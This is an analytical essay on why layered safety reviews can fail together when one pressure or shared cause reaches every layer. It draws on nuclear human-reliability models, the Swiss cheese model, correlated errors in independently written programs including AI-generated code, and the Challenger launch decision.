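# Correlated failure of layered oversight when one pressure affects every review layer

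## What layered review is and how one pressure can reach every layer

In layered oversight, several people or bodies examine a risky decision, in sequence or in parallel, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Each person, team or body that can object to the decision or stop it is a review layer. Hospitals, airlines, nuclear operators, space agencies, financial auditors and companies that build advanced AI systems all rely on some version of it. A known flaw is that a single influence, such as a leader's deadline or a client who pays for several of the reviews, can weaken all the layers at once, in which case four reviews may give little more protection than one.

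Suppose a company wants to sell a large home battery. Its engineers must approve the design, and then an internal safety office outside their chain of management checks their work. The board of directors decides whether to sell the battery, which also needs a government regulator's approval. The company accepts the delay and expense of these reviews because different reviewers miss different things. An engineer who has spent two years on the design may have stopped noticing its weak point, while a safety officer who has investigated battery fires will look for it immediately. Directors may know little about battery chemistry, but they can ask why everyone is in a hurry. The regulator has seen competitors' products fail.

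The nuclear industry has a close real-world equivalent. *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), by a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls for each plant operator to have competent technical staff, multiple checks on safety decisions, an oversight team outside the plant's line management, and a board that challenges the executives. A regulator then oversees the operator.

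### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers use the term defence in depth for the general idea that a hazardous system should have several successive protections, so that when one fails, another prevents or limits the harm. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels for a nuclear plant. The first is careful design and operation, which should prevent abnormal conditions. The second is control systems that correct abnormal conditions when they occur, and the third is dedicated safety systems that deal with the accident if that correction fails. The fourth is measures to limit a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant.

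The 1996 report treats the independence of the levels as a key element, since a failure at one level should not carry over to the next. It also recognizes that one event can make several levels fail together. A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for coping with it. The report's measures against fire include physically separating duplicate safety systems. It is less obvious how to achieve a similar separation when the protections are people.

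Many people outside nuclear engineering know defence in depth through the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. He drew the protections as slices of cheese between a hazard and its victims. Reason explained in *Human error* (2000) that every slice has holes, which come from two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers build in, often without knowing it, and can lie dormant for years. The holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because harm usually requires the holes in many slices to "momentarily line up".

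*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random, and a hazard that gets through when the holes in every slice happen to line up. On this reading, accidents are a matter of bad luck. The holes in one slice are independent of the holes in the next, so each extra slice multiplies the protection.

In the same article, Reason wrote that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. But the drawing doesn't show those circumstances. Perneger noticed that Reason's 1997 version had included causal pathways behind the holes and that the simpler 2000 version left them out.

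It is hard to say how many people take the picture to be about chance. Perneger surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them in health care policy and quality management. On average, they judged about two thirds of 23 statements about it correctly, when guessing would have got half right. He did not ask whether they thought the holes were unrelated, but his results suggest that even people who use the picture at work do not agree on what it means.

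AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an online glossary entry from the US government's patient-safety agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that the holes do not line up only by chance. Its example is a surgeon operating on the wrong side of a patient. Three checks should prevent this: a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a second look at the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail at once. A hurried technologist may mislabel the film or hang it backwards, and the surgeon may be too rushed to notice. The surgeon may also first meet the patient on the operating table, where nobody signs the site because the patient is unconscious. The entry says that in health care the holes line up "distressingly commonly" compared with what independence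 would predict. It gives no figures, so this is best taken as expert judgement, but the example makes the mechanism clear.

A wrong model of accidents can lead to wrong findings. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, a model's assumptions shape the procedure investigators follow and so influence their results. An investigator who expects separate holes will tend to list separate holes. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute makes this complaint about the US Navy's thinking after the 2020 fire aboard the USS Bonhomme Richard. Two safeguards that each work 90 percent of the time will together stop 99 percent of fires only if their failures are unrelated. On a ship with a poor command climate, sailors may neglect the watertight doors and also keep a careless watch. The article warns that officers who assume safeguards fail independently will be less alert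 to catastrophe where many protections are in place.

### Pressure and the two kinds of independence

Haste in the operating room and a bad command climate are different kinds of factors, and only some such factors are pressures. A pressure is anything that leaves a reviewer worse off after an unfavourable finding than after a favourable one. The reviewer might lose a bonus, a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues, or might only have to sit through three weeks of unpleasant meetings. A shared pressure is one that reaches two or more review layers at the same time.

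Pressure can work without anyone making threats or wanting a bad outcome. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) tells a story from the Victorian Royal Navy, which had few battles to fight and many idle sailors. Captains won promotion by having the shiniest ships, so crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and filed and polished them until they gleamed but no longer kept water out. Presumably no admiral wanted leaky warships, but a captain who insisted on dull, sound doors would have risked his career.

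At the battery company, the chief executive has promised retailers that the product will be in shops by November. Two of forty batteries overheat in a test, and it is unclear whether the batteries or the test equipment is at fault. The engineers would miss their deadline and lose their bonuses if they redesigned the product, so they decide that the equipment was probably to blame. The head of the safety office has doubts. She does not work for the engineers' manager, but the chief executive sets her budget, and she would need to show that the engineers' explanation is wrong. The directors, who have already told the company's lenders that sales start in November, see a summary that puts the two failures in a footnote. The regulator's officials know that their minister has announced hundreds of jobs at the new factory, which will open only if the launch goes ahead. They ask one question about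 the test and accept the answer.

Everyone in this story may be honest. They all faced the same doubtful result, and each had less to lose by accepting it than by pursuing it. If the fault was real and the safety officer's objection prevented a fire, she would have no fire to point to and would look like the person who missed the Christmas season. Reason makes a related observation about reliability, that successful outcomes rarely attract attention. If the safety officer approved the battery and a house burned down, the blame would come much later, and she would share it with the three other groups that approved it.

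The company's safety office has its own reporting line, and the regulator has a different employer and its own legal powers. This separation by employer, reporting line or legal status is called formal independence. For four reviews to give the protection of four separate checks, the company needs statistical independence, which means that the failure of one layer doesn't change the probability that another fails. The layers in this example clearly lack it. If pressure from the November deadline was strong enough to make the engineers explain away two overheated batteries, the safety office was probably feeling it too.

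Either kind of independence can exist without the other. Two engineers who share a desk and a boss may have unrelated blind spots, so their checks could be close to statistically independent without any formal separation. Formal independence is much easier to verify because it is visible on an organisation chart. Verifying statistical independence requires a record of which faults each layer caught and missed, and most organisations have too few serious failures to compile one.

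In their 2017 recommendations, the nuclear experts wanted the internal oversight team to sit outside the management line that runs the plant. The team would report to the chief operating officer or the chief executive, with "perhaps" a route to the board in exceptional cases. This protects the team from a plant manager with a production target, but much less so if the chief executive set the target. The group named inappropriate leadership and groupthink as failures that can disable several organisational safeguards together, and it conceded that outsiders may not see the industry's peer reviews as truly independent. It claimed that its layers guard against such failures but offered no measurements to support this.

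Review layers have a correlated failure when they fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one cause makes several components fail, such as a flood in a room full of pumps. Shared pressure can cause correlated failure among reviewers, but it does not always do so, since some people accept the consequences and object anyway.

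### How a pressure gets from one layer to the next

A single pressure can reach several review layers in four ways. A senior person who wants a favourable answer can give orders to the reviewers or their managers. The organisation under review, or someone with a stake in its success, can supply the reviewers' income. A regulator may rely on the regulated firm's expertise and need its staff to explain the product or even carry out part of the review, so it cannot easily risk falling out with them. Finally, whoever controls promotions and dismissals can make people in separate offices worry about displeasing the same person.

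In the 1980s, a slump in shipping weakened several organisations that should have kept ships safe, even though they had no common boss. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, studied tanker and ferry accidents and mapped these organisations, which included insurers, national maritime administrations and classification societies, the private bodies that certify a ship's construction and condition. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, concluded that competition in the depressed market had neutralised the insurers and the national administrations, that shipowners influenced the classification societies, and that the owners and classification societies did not keep legislators properly informed.

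Rasmussen also explained why this kind of erosion is hard to notice. In a system with many defences, cutting a corner in one has no immediate visible effect because the others still hold. People in other departments, under the same pressure to save money, cut corners in their own defences and see no effect either. The risk each of them takes depends on what the others have done, which none of them can see. Rasmussen concluded that where pressure to cut costs dominates, layered defences are likely to degenerate together over time.

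He went further and argued from court reports that the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl resulted from a drift towards accident under competitive pressure, rather than a coincidence of independent failures. The capsizing of the ferry at Zeebrugge fits this well, since in his account the people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and the ship's operation had each been economising locally. Chernobyl fits badly, because a Soviet power station had no competitors in the ordinary sense. Reason stresses other motives there, including the prestige that managers expected from a successful test and the confidence of operators who had recently won an award for output. Accident reports also leave out organisations that faced the same pressure without an accident, so it is hard to know from them how much the pressure raised the danger.

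Reason argued that culture connects the slices. Defences are spread throughout an organisation, and he thought only culture was widespread enough to weaken them all. He listed time pressure and cost-cutting among the forces at work in a bad culture, and he thought its most insidious effect was that people leave known holes open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, managers in London knew that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office. The group treasurer later said there had always been something more pressing.

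This seems right to me in outline as a description of what happens inside one company, but the claim that *only* culture can do it is too strong. A minister's wishes or a falling market can affect both a firm and its regulator, even though the regulator does not belong to the firm's culture. Culture is also broader than pressure. People who sincerely believe that a plant is safe may fail to ask questions even when they would face no penalty for asking.

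### Joint failures with other causes

Layers can fail together even when no reviewer has anything to lose by objecting. One cause is shared evidence. If a faulty thermometer at the battery company reads ten degrees low and all four layers rely on the same test report, all four will approve a dangerous battery in good conscience. Another cause is a shared tool or contractor. If the safety office and the regulator each commission what they think is a separate test, but both use the same laboratory, it can make the same mistake twice. The remaining cause is deference. If the regulator looks only briefly at the battery because the safety office has a good reputation, it can miss the safety office's mistake.

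The two problems need different remedies. A second thermometer fixes the first but does nothing about a November deadline. Complete job security lets a reviewer stand up to the chief executive, but that reviewer can still be wrong about the temperature.

Real cases mix these causes, and telling them apart takes evidence about what each reviewer knew and stood to lose. In the patient-safety glossary's example of a mislabelled X-ray, haste produced the wrong label, but the film could then mislead even a surgeon who was not rushed.

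## How shared pressure changes the probability that every layer fails

When review layers fail independently, the probability that all of them miss an unsafe design is the product of their separate miss rates. If each of the battery company's four layers misses, and so approves, 15 percent of unsafe designs, two layers together would let through about 2 in 100, and all four about 5 in 10,000.

Shared pressure removes this independence, and a short formula shows how much protection is lost.

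### Two situations behind one average

Let q be the chance that pressure is present, and suppose that when it is present it reaches all n layers. Each layer misses an unsafe design with probability a when there is no pressure, and with a higher probability b when there is. Within each of these two situations the layers' misses are unrelated, so the product rule works there. Weighting the two products by how often each situation occurs gives

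P(all fail) = (1 − q)aⁿ + qbⁿ

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose pressure is present in one decision in ten (q = 0.1), and each layer's miss rate is a = 0.1 without pressure and b = 0.6 with it. The average miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15, the same as before. But the probability that all four layers fail is 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.6⁴ = 0.00009 + 0.01296, or about 0.013. If the layers failed independently, it would be 0.15⁴, or about 0.0005, so shared pressure makes total failure about 26 times more likely. Examining the layers one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each has a 15 percent miss rate in both cases.

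Almost all of the risk comes from the tenth of decisions made under pressure. In those decisions, about 13 percent of unsafe designs get past all four layers, which is more than a single layer misses without pressure.

Each time a layer misses an unsafe design, the miss is evidence that the pressure is present, which makes it more likely that the next layer will miss the design too.

| Layers that have already missed | Chance that pressure is present | Chance that the next layer misses |
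|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% |
| One | 40% | 30% |
| Two | 80% | 50% |
| Three | 96% | 58% |
| Four | 99% | 60% |

If the layers failed independently, the last column would stay at 15 percent in every row, and a fifth layer would cut the remaining risk by 85 percent. With the shared pressure, a fifth layer cuts it by about 40 percent, from 0.0130 to 0.0078. The company would need eleven layers to get the risk below 0.0005, the level it thought four layers gave it.

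Better training in ordinary conditions hardly reduces the probability that all four layers fail. Even if every layer became perfect whenever pressure was absent, that probability would fall by less than 1 percent. Halving the frequency of pressure would roughly halve it. The largest gain comes from making one layer immune, so that it misses only 10 percent of unsafe designs even under pressure. The probability that all four fail then drops from 0.013 to about 0.002, a bigger improvement than the company would get from adding three more ordinary layers.

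### What unanimous approval is worth

People outside a review usually see only its result. To calculate how likely a design is to be unsafe after four approvals, suppose that 10 percent of designs are unsafe and that safe designs always pass. Of 100,000 designs, the layers approve all 90,000 safe ones. If the layers were independent, they would also approve about 5 of the 10,000 unsafe ones, so an approved design would be unsafe with probability 0.00006. With the mixture of pressured and unpressured decisions, they approve about 130 unsafe designs, and the probability is 0.0014. If pressure is known to be present, they approve about 1,300 of every 10,000 unsafe designs, and the probability is 0.014.

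So if everyone was under pressure, the product rule underestimates the danger by a factor of about 250. The reviews still help, because without them 10 percent of the designs on sale would be unsafe rather than 1.4 percent.

In this example, four approvals are almost no evidence of pressure. Most designs are safe and would pass with or without it, so the approvals raise the probability that pressure was present only from 10 percent to 10.1 percent. If unpressured reviewers also rejected some safe designs, a long run of approvals would be stronger evidence of pressure.

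### The beta factor and the floor it sets

Engineers have the same problem with duplicate pumps and generators, which can fail together because they share a design or maintenance. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), a manual for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the beta factor among the standard models for hardware failures with a common cause.

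Beta, written β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables all its duplicates as well. The other failures are independent. If each of n components fails with probability p, then approximately

P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding components shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. With illustrative values of p = 0.15 and β = 0.1, the probability that all components fail is 0.0153 with four components and 0.0150 with ten. Adding more components cannot reduce it below 0.0150.

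The pressure formula behaves the same way when b = 1, meaning that pressure makes every layer miss for certain. The probability that every layer fails then cannot fall below q, the chance of pressure itself. With b = 0.6 there is no such floor, because each additional reviewer still has a 40 percent chance of objecting under pressure. Which case is more realistic depends on the kind of pressure. If a head of government can order every reviewer to approve, an extra reviewer adds almost no protection. An extra reviewer helps more when the pressure is the threat of a lost bonus, which is unlikely to silence everybody.

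Nuclear analysts also set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors. Whaley and colleagues discuss a recommendation that it should not go below 1 in 100,000. The limit was mainly meant to make analysts consider whether the errors were related, and they may use a lower figure if they have good reason to think the errors were unrelated. The manual also points out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who calculates an error probability that small has probably left out causes that are just as likely.

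### Dependence between human checks in nuclear plants

The most widely used numbers for related human errors come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) described in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US regulator. They considered one person who does a task and a second, equally accurate, who checks it. If the two people's errors were unrelated, the probability that both fail would be the square of one person's error rate, but Swain and Guttmann thought it "most unusual" for such errors to be unrelated.

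THERP divides the range from no dependence to complete dependence into five levels. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the equations from the final 1983 edition. In the table, p is the probability that a person fails when there is no dependence, and the last two columns show the results of the equations at p = 0.1.

| Level of dependence | Chance of failing after the previous person failed | Result at p = 0.1 | Four people all fail |
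|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0003 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0012 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55 | 0.017 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last column uses the handbook's simplifying assumption that only the immediately preceding failure affects the chance of the next one. Moving from zero to high dependence makes a joint failure of four people 166 times more likely, so the analyst's choice of dependence level can affect the result more than any one person's error rate.

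Swain and Guttmann advised choosing a level of dependence by how close two actions are in time and space, and by how similar the people are in status, training and responsibility. They were thinking mainly of operators at control panels. By most of these criteria, a company safety office and a regulator in another city would look almost independent, even if the same minister's announcement worried both. The handbook also covers common causes, with the example of high stress, which makes a person more likely to make errors on every task.

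Whaley and Kelly's *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (2012), which covers a simplified method derived from THERP, comes closer to the case of separate reviewers. They warn that different crews and long intervals do not guarantee independence, because an organisation's culture or mindset can connect them. But they also object to assuming dependence routinely. For whole tasks, as opposed to individual button presses, they regard independence as the normal case and want a compelling reason for assuming dependence. They add that an analyst who has already raised every error rate to allow for stress may not need a separate adjustment for dependence. Likewise, in the pressure formula, someone who knows that pressure is present should use b for every layer and multiply.

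SPAR-H has a rule for repeated checks that resembles the rising miss rates in the pressure example. It assigns at least moderate dependence to the third error in a series and at least high dependence to the fourth. At p = 0.1, with no dependence between the first two people, all four fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55, or about 0.0013, which is 13 times the independent figure. Whaley and colleagues restrict the rule to people who look over an operator's shoulder to check the work, and analysts may depart from it if they explain why. Applying its numbers directly to boards and regulators would be a mistake.

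#### Where the THERP levels came from

The five levels rest on judgement, as Swain and Guttmann acknowledged when they wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations". According to Yang and Park, the values had no documented technical basis, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park began to re-estimate them from experiments. They first showed that all five equations give the chance of a second failure as d + (1 − d)p. The degree of dependence, d, is 0 at the zero level, 5 percent at low, about 14 percent at moderate, 50 percent at high and 100 percent at complete. Researchers can therefore estimate d by counting how often people who failed one action also failed a later one.

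Yang and Park used data from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates of dependence (d) ranged from about 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level. Yang and Park concluded that no single level could represent such a wide range.

However, the estimates depend on very few failures. In the pair with the lowest estimate, 5 of 15 students failed the first action and one of those five also failed the second. Without that one student, the estimate would have been zero. All eight pairs had one or two joint failures, and the absence of pairs with none probably pushes the estimates up. Yang and Park also had to take the basic error rate, 0.001, from SPAR-H. They call the analysis preliminary and offer no replacement values. Their main contribution so far is a way to replace the old judgements with measurements, though they measured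 one person's successive actions rather than one person's review of another's work.

THERP's equations can also conflict with the laws of probability at complete dependence, the top of the scale, according to *Human Failure Event Dependence* (2016), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory. Suppose one check fails 10 percent of the time and the next only 1 percent. They can fail together at most 1 percent of the time, so the second can fail in at most a tenth of the cases where the first does. Complete dependence would put that share at 100 percent.

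### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson made an early measurement of joint failures without shared pressure. They tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the programs then vote on each answer. The hope was that different programmers would make different mistakes.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats an experiment by Knight and Leveson. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would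 have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry. The students had no incentive to make the same mistakes, but many of them found the same parts of the problem hard.

Ron and colleagues replaced the students with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs, including some in different languages and from different agents, made the same error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that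 passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst program failed more than 10,000 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Correlation reduced the value of the extra programs but didn't eliminate it. The experiment used only one specification, and 27 of the 48 programs made no errors, which left relatively few faulty ones to compare.

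In a broader study with similar results, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30 percent. Using different models helps, but much less than their number suggests. These percentages do not apply directly to layered oversight, because a vote of five fails when three programs are wrong, whereas layered oversight allows harm only when every layer misses it.

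The theory behind these results resembles the pressure formula. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) restates a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some cases are harder than others for everyone. The probability that a flaw gets past both its builder and its checker is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. For two layers in the pressure example, the product and the covariance are each 0.0225, so both layers miss a flaw twice as often as they would if their failures were independent.

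The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the covariance. Suppose nobody is under pressure but a tenth of faults are hard to see, and each layer misses 60 percent of the hard ones and 10 percent of the rest. The probability that all four layers miss a fault is again 0.013. A record of joint misses is therefore not enough to establish that pressure caused them. The covariance can also be negative, if one reviewer is strong where another is weak. Ghanem cites work by Littlewood and Miller showing that deliberately different methods could, in principle, do better than independent ones.

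### What the models leave out

The pressure formula treats pressure as either on or off. Real pressure varies, and this variation makes joint failure more likely even if the average miss rate stays the same. Suppose half of the pressured decisions involve mild pressure, with a miss rate of 0.3, and the other half severe pressure, with a miss rate of 0.9. The average under pressure is still 0.6, but the probability that all four layers fail rises from 0.013 to 0.033, because all four often miss together under severe pressure.

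The example also uses the same q for safe and unsafe designs. This is doubtful, because a design with an unsolved fault is more likely to be late, and a late project is more likely to pressure its reviewers. If 30 percent of unsafe designs were reviewed under pressure, all four layers would miss about 39 in 1,000 of them instead of 13.

Layers also affect one another. In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) distinguish two ways human errors can be related. In one, two actions depend on the same factor, such as a confusing procedure, so a failure in the first is evidence that the factor is bad. The pressure formula has this structure. In the other, the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. For example, a crew that misdiagnoses a fault then has less time and more stress when it tries to recover.

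Something similar can happen in a series of reviews. Once the engineers, the safety office and the board have approved the battery, a regulator who objects has to contradict all three, and the company will have spent more money. If the miss rates under pressure rose from 0.6 at the first layer to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the chance that all four fail would be 0.030, more than double the original figure. Reviewers may also relax because they expect others to check. Earlier reviews can also make later reviewers more careful. Swain and Guttmann mention rivals whose errors make each other more careful, but they left such cases out of their model because they considered them rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant. A regulator that distrusts a company might well look harder at a design that the company's safety office approved quickly.

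To use the formula, an organisation would have to estimate q, a and b, and b is the hardest to measure. Ghanem proposes planting known flaws and comparing how often a checker misses them with how often it misses the builder's own flaws. This could reveal whether two layers share blind spots. If reviewers lose nothing by reporting a planted flaw, however, the test measures a, but almost all of the risk in the example depends on b.

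## Leadership and schedule pressure in NASA's launch reviews

Accident inquiries can sometimes show what reviewers do when objecting would have bad consequences for them, because investigators question people who made decisions under real pressure. But inquiries usually follow a disaster, so they rarely cover cases where a reviewer's objection prevented one. NASA has three well-documented cases. It lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and in 2024 it sent two astronauts into orbit on a test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, then decided not to bring them home in it.

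### Challenger and the teleconference before the launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments in Utah. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back into a gap, and the night before the launch was exceptionally cold for Florida.

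According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels, from the contractors at Level IV up to Level I.

| Level | Reviewers | What they knew of the engineers' objection | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol, which certified its own boosters in writing | Its own engineers raised it | Advised against launch, then reversed |
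| III | Booster and shuttle project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | They heard all of it | Argued against it and kept it at their level |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager | Nothing | Went ahead |
| I | Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight | Nothing | Went ahead |

In the last 48 hours before a launch, a Mission Management Team took over and asked everyone to report new problems.

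The readiness paperwork for this flight did not mention the O-ring problem at any level. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring failed in a joint on an earlier flight, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

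On 27 January, high winds forced NASA to postpone the launch by a day. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch pad might drop to 18°F (−8°C) overnight, and they arranged a teleconference with Marshall's managers. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, described a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Afterwards he had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

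Marshall's managers disliked this advice. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F, so cold might not be the explanation. When the managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he admitted he couldn't. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and said it might delay the flight until April. He later told the Commission that people had taken this remark out of context and that he did not believe Thiokol's staff in Utah had heard it.

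Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision. When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol recommended launching, saying that the temperature data were inconclusive and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

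The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its own engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The managers involved remembered it differently. Mason said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many other flights.

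Hardy's promise not to overrule the contractor gave Thiokol a veto in practice. Anyone who wanted to launch therefore had to change only Thiokol's mind, even though the veto looks like a strong protection.

### The reversal of the burden of proof

Lund's explanation for changing his mind is probably the most useful testimony in the inquiry. He said that for years Thiokol had to defend its position that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol's managers could not. He noticed only days later that the roles had switched.

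Engineers normally bear the burden of proving that a launch is safe, so missing data stop it. If they must instead prove that it is unsafe, the launch can go ahead despite the missing data. Thiokol had no record of a launch anywhere near 26°F, which under the normal rule would have been a reason to wait.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers had faced an impossible task. They could not have proved that the cold would make every joint fail, because only one of the six joints of this type did.

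While his colleagues in Utah talked privately, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, tried to restore the normal rule. He understood that NASA had qualified the booster only down to 40°F, and he could not see how the agency could accept a recommendation to fly below that. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much fuel would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold. He also said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

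### Where the objection stopped

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II, although his deputy had advised him to alert Aldrich. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said the seals were a Level III issue that Level III had resolved.

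At five in the morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Lucas was outside the formal chain for launch decisions and told nobody above him. A second contractor, Rockwell, did not think it was safe to launch with so much ice on the pad. The Commission found that the people who made the launch decision had not clearly understood this objection either.

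Other channels failed too. NASA required projects to log every flight anomaly so that Level II could review it, but Marshall had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Headquarters and Marshall had discussed the joint in the summer of 1985 without involving Aldrich's office. So people at headquarters knew something about the fault, even though Moore did not know about the argument on the eve of the launch.

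NASA's safety staff might have taken the objection to higher management, but the Rogers Commission reported in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program" that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that none sat on the Mission Management Team.

The pressure formula assumes that every layer sees the design and has some chance of objecting. Aldrich and Moore had almost no chance to object to this decision, however willing they might have been to stop a launch. When a pressured layer controls what information reaches later layers, the later layers' miss rate can approach 100 percent even if they feel no pressure themselves. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation. His testimony may reflect hindsight, but nobody told him about the recommendation before the launch.

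The Commission traced the pressure mainly to NASA's own ambitions. The agency flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990, which left little time for repairs and training. After looking into rumours of outside interference, the Commission concluded that NASA officials had made the launch decision themselves.

### Vaughan's account of the same decision

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule, but after studying the records, she concluded that they had generally followed the rules, including the procedures for waivers. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, presents her findings alongside other views of the disaster.

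Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how NASA came to accept O-ring damage on the shuttle. When engineers first found the damage, it was a departure from what the design allowed. They analysed it, decided there was enough margin, and flew again. When the next shuttle came back safely with similar damage, that seemed to confirm their analysis, and they came to expect the damage. Each slightly worse case then looked like a small step from the last. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure mattered as part of a working culture that everyone took for granted, so it could shape decisions without anyone knowingly choosing the schedule over safety.

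Some of the Rogers Commission's own evidence supports Vaughan. The Commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers thought O-ring erosion was a critical risk. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures despite the damage, and Lund said the erosion had not been a major concern. The Commission's account of the joint problem is also close to Vaughan's: NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise it, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

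But *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports a harsher verdict from the Commission, that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986, put less weight on communication. It thought the fundamental problem was several years of poor technical decisions by people who had enough information to act.

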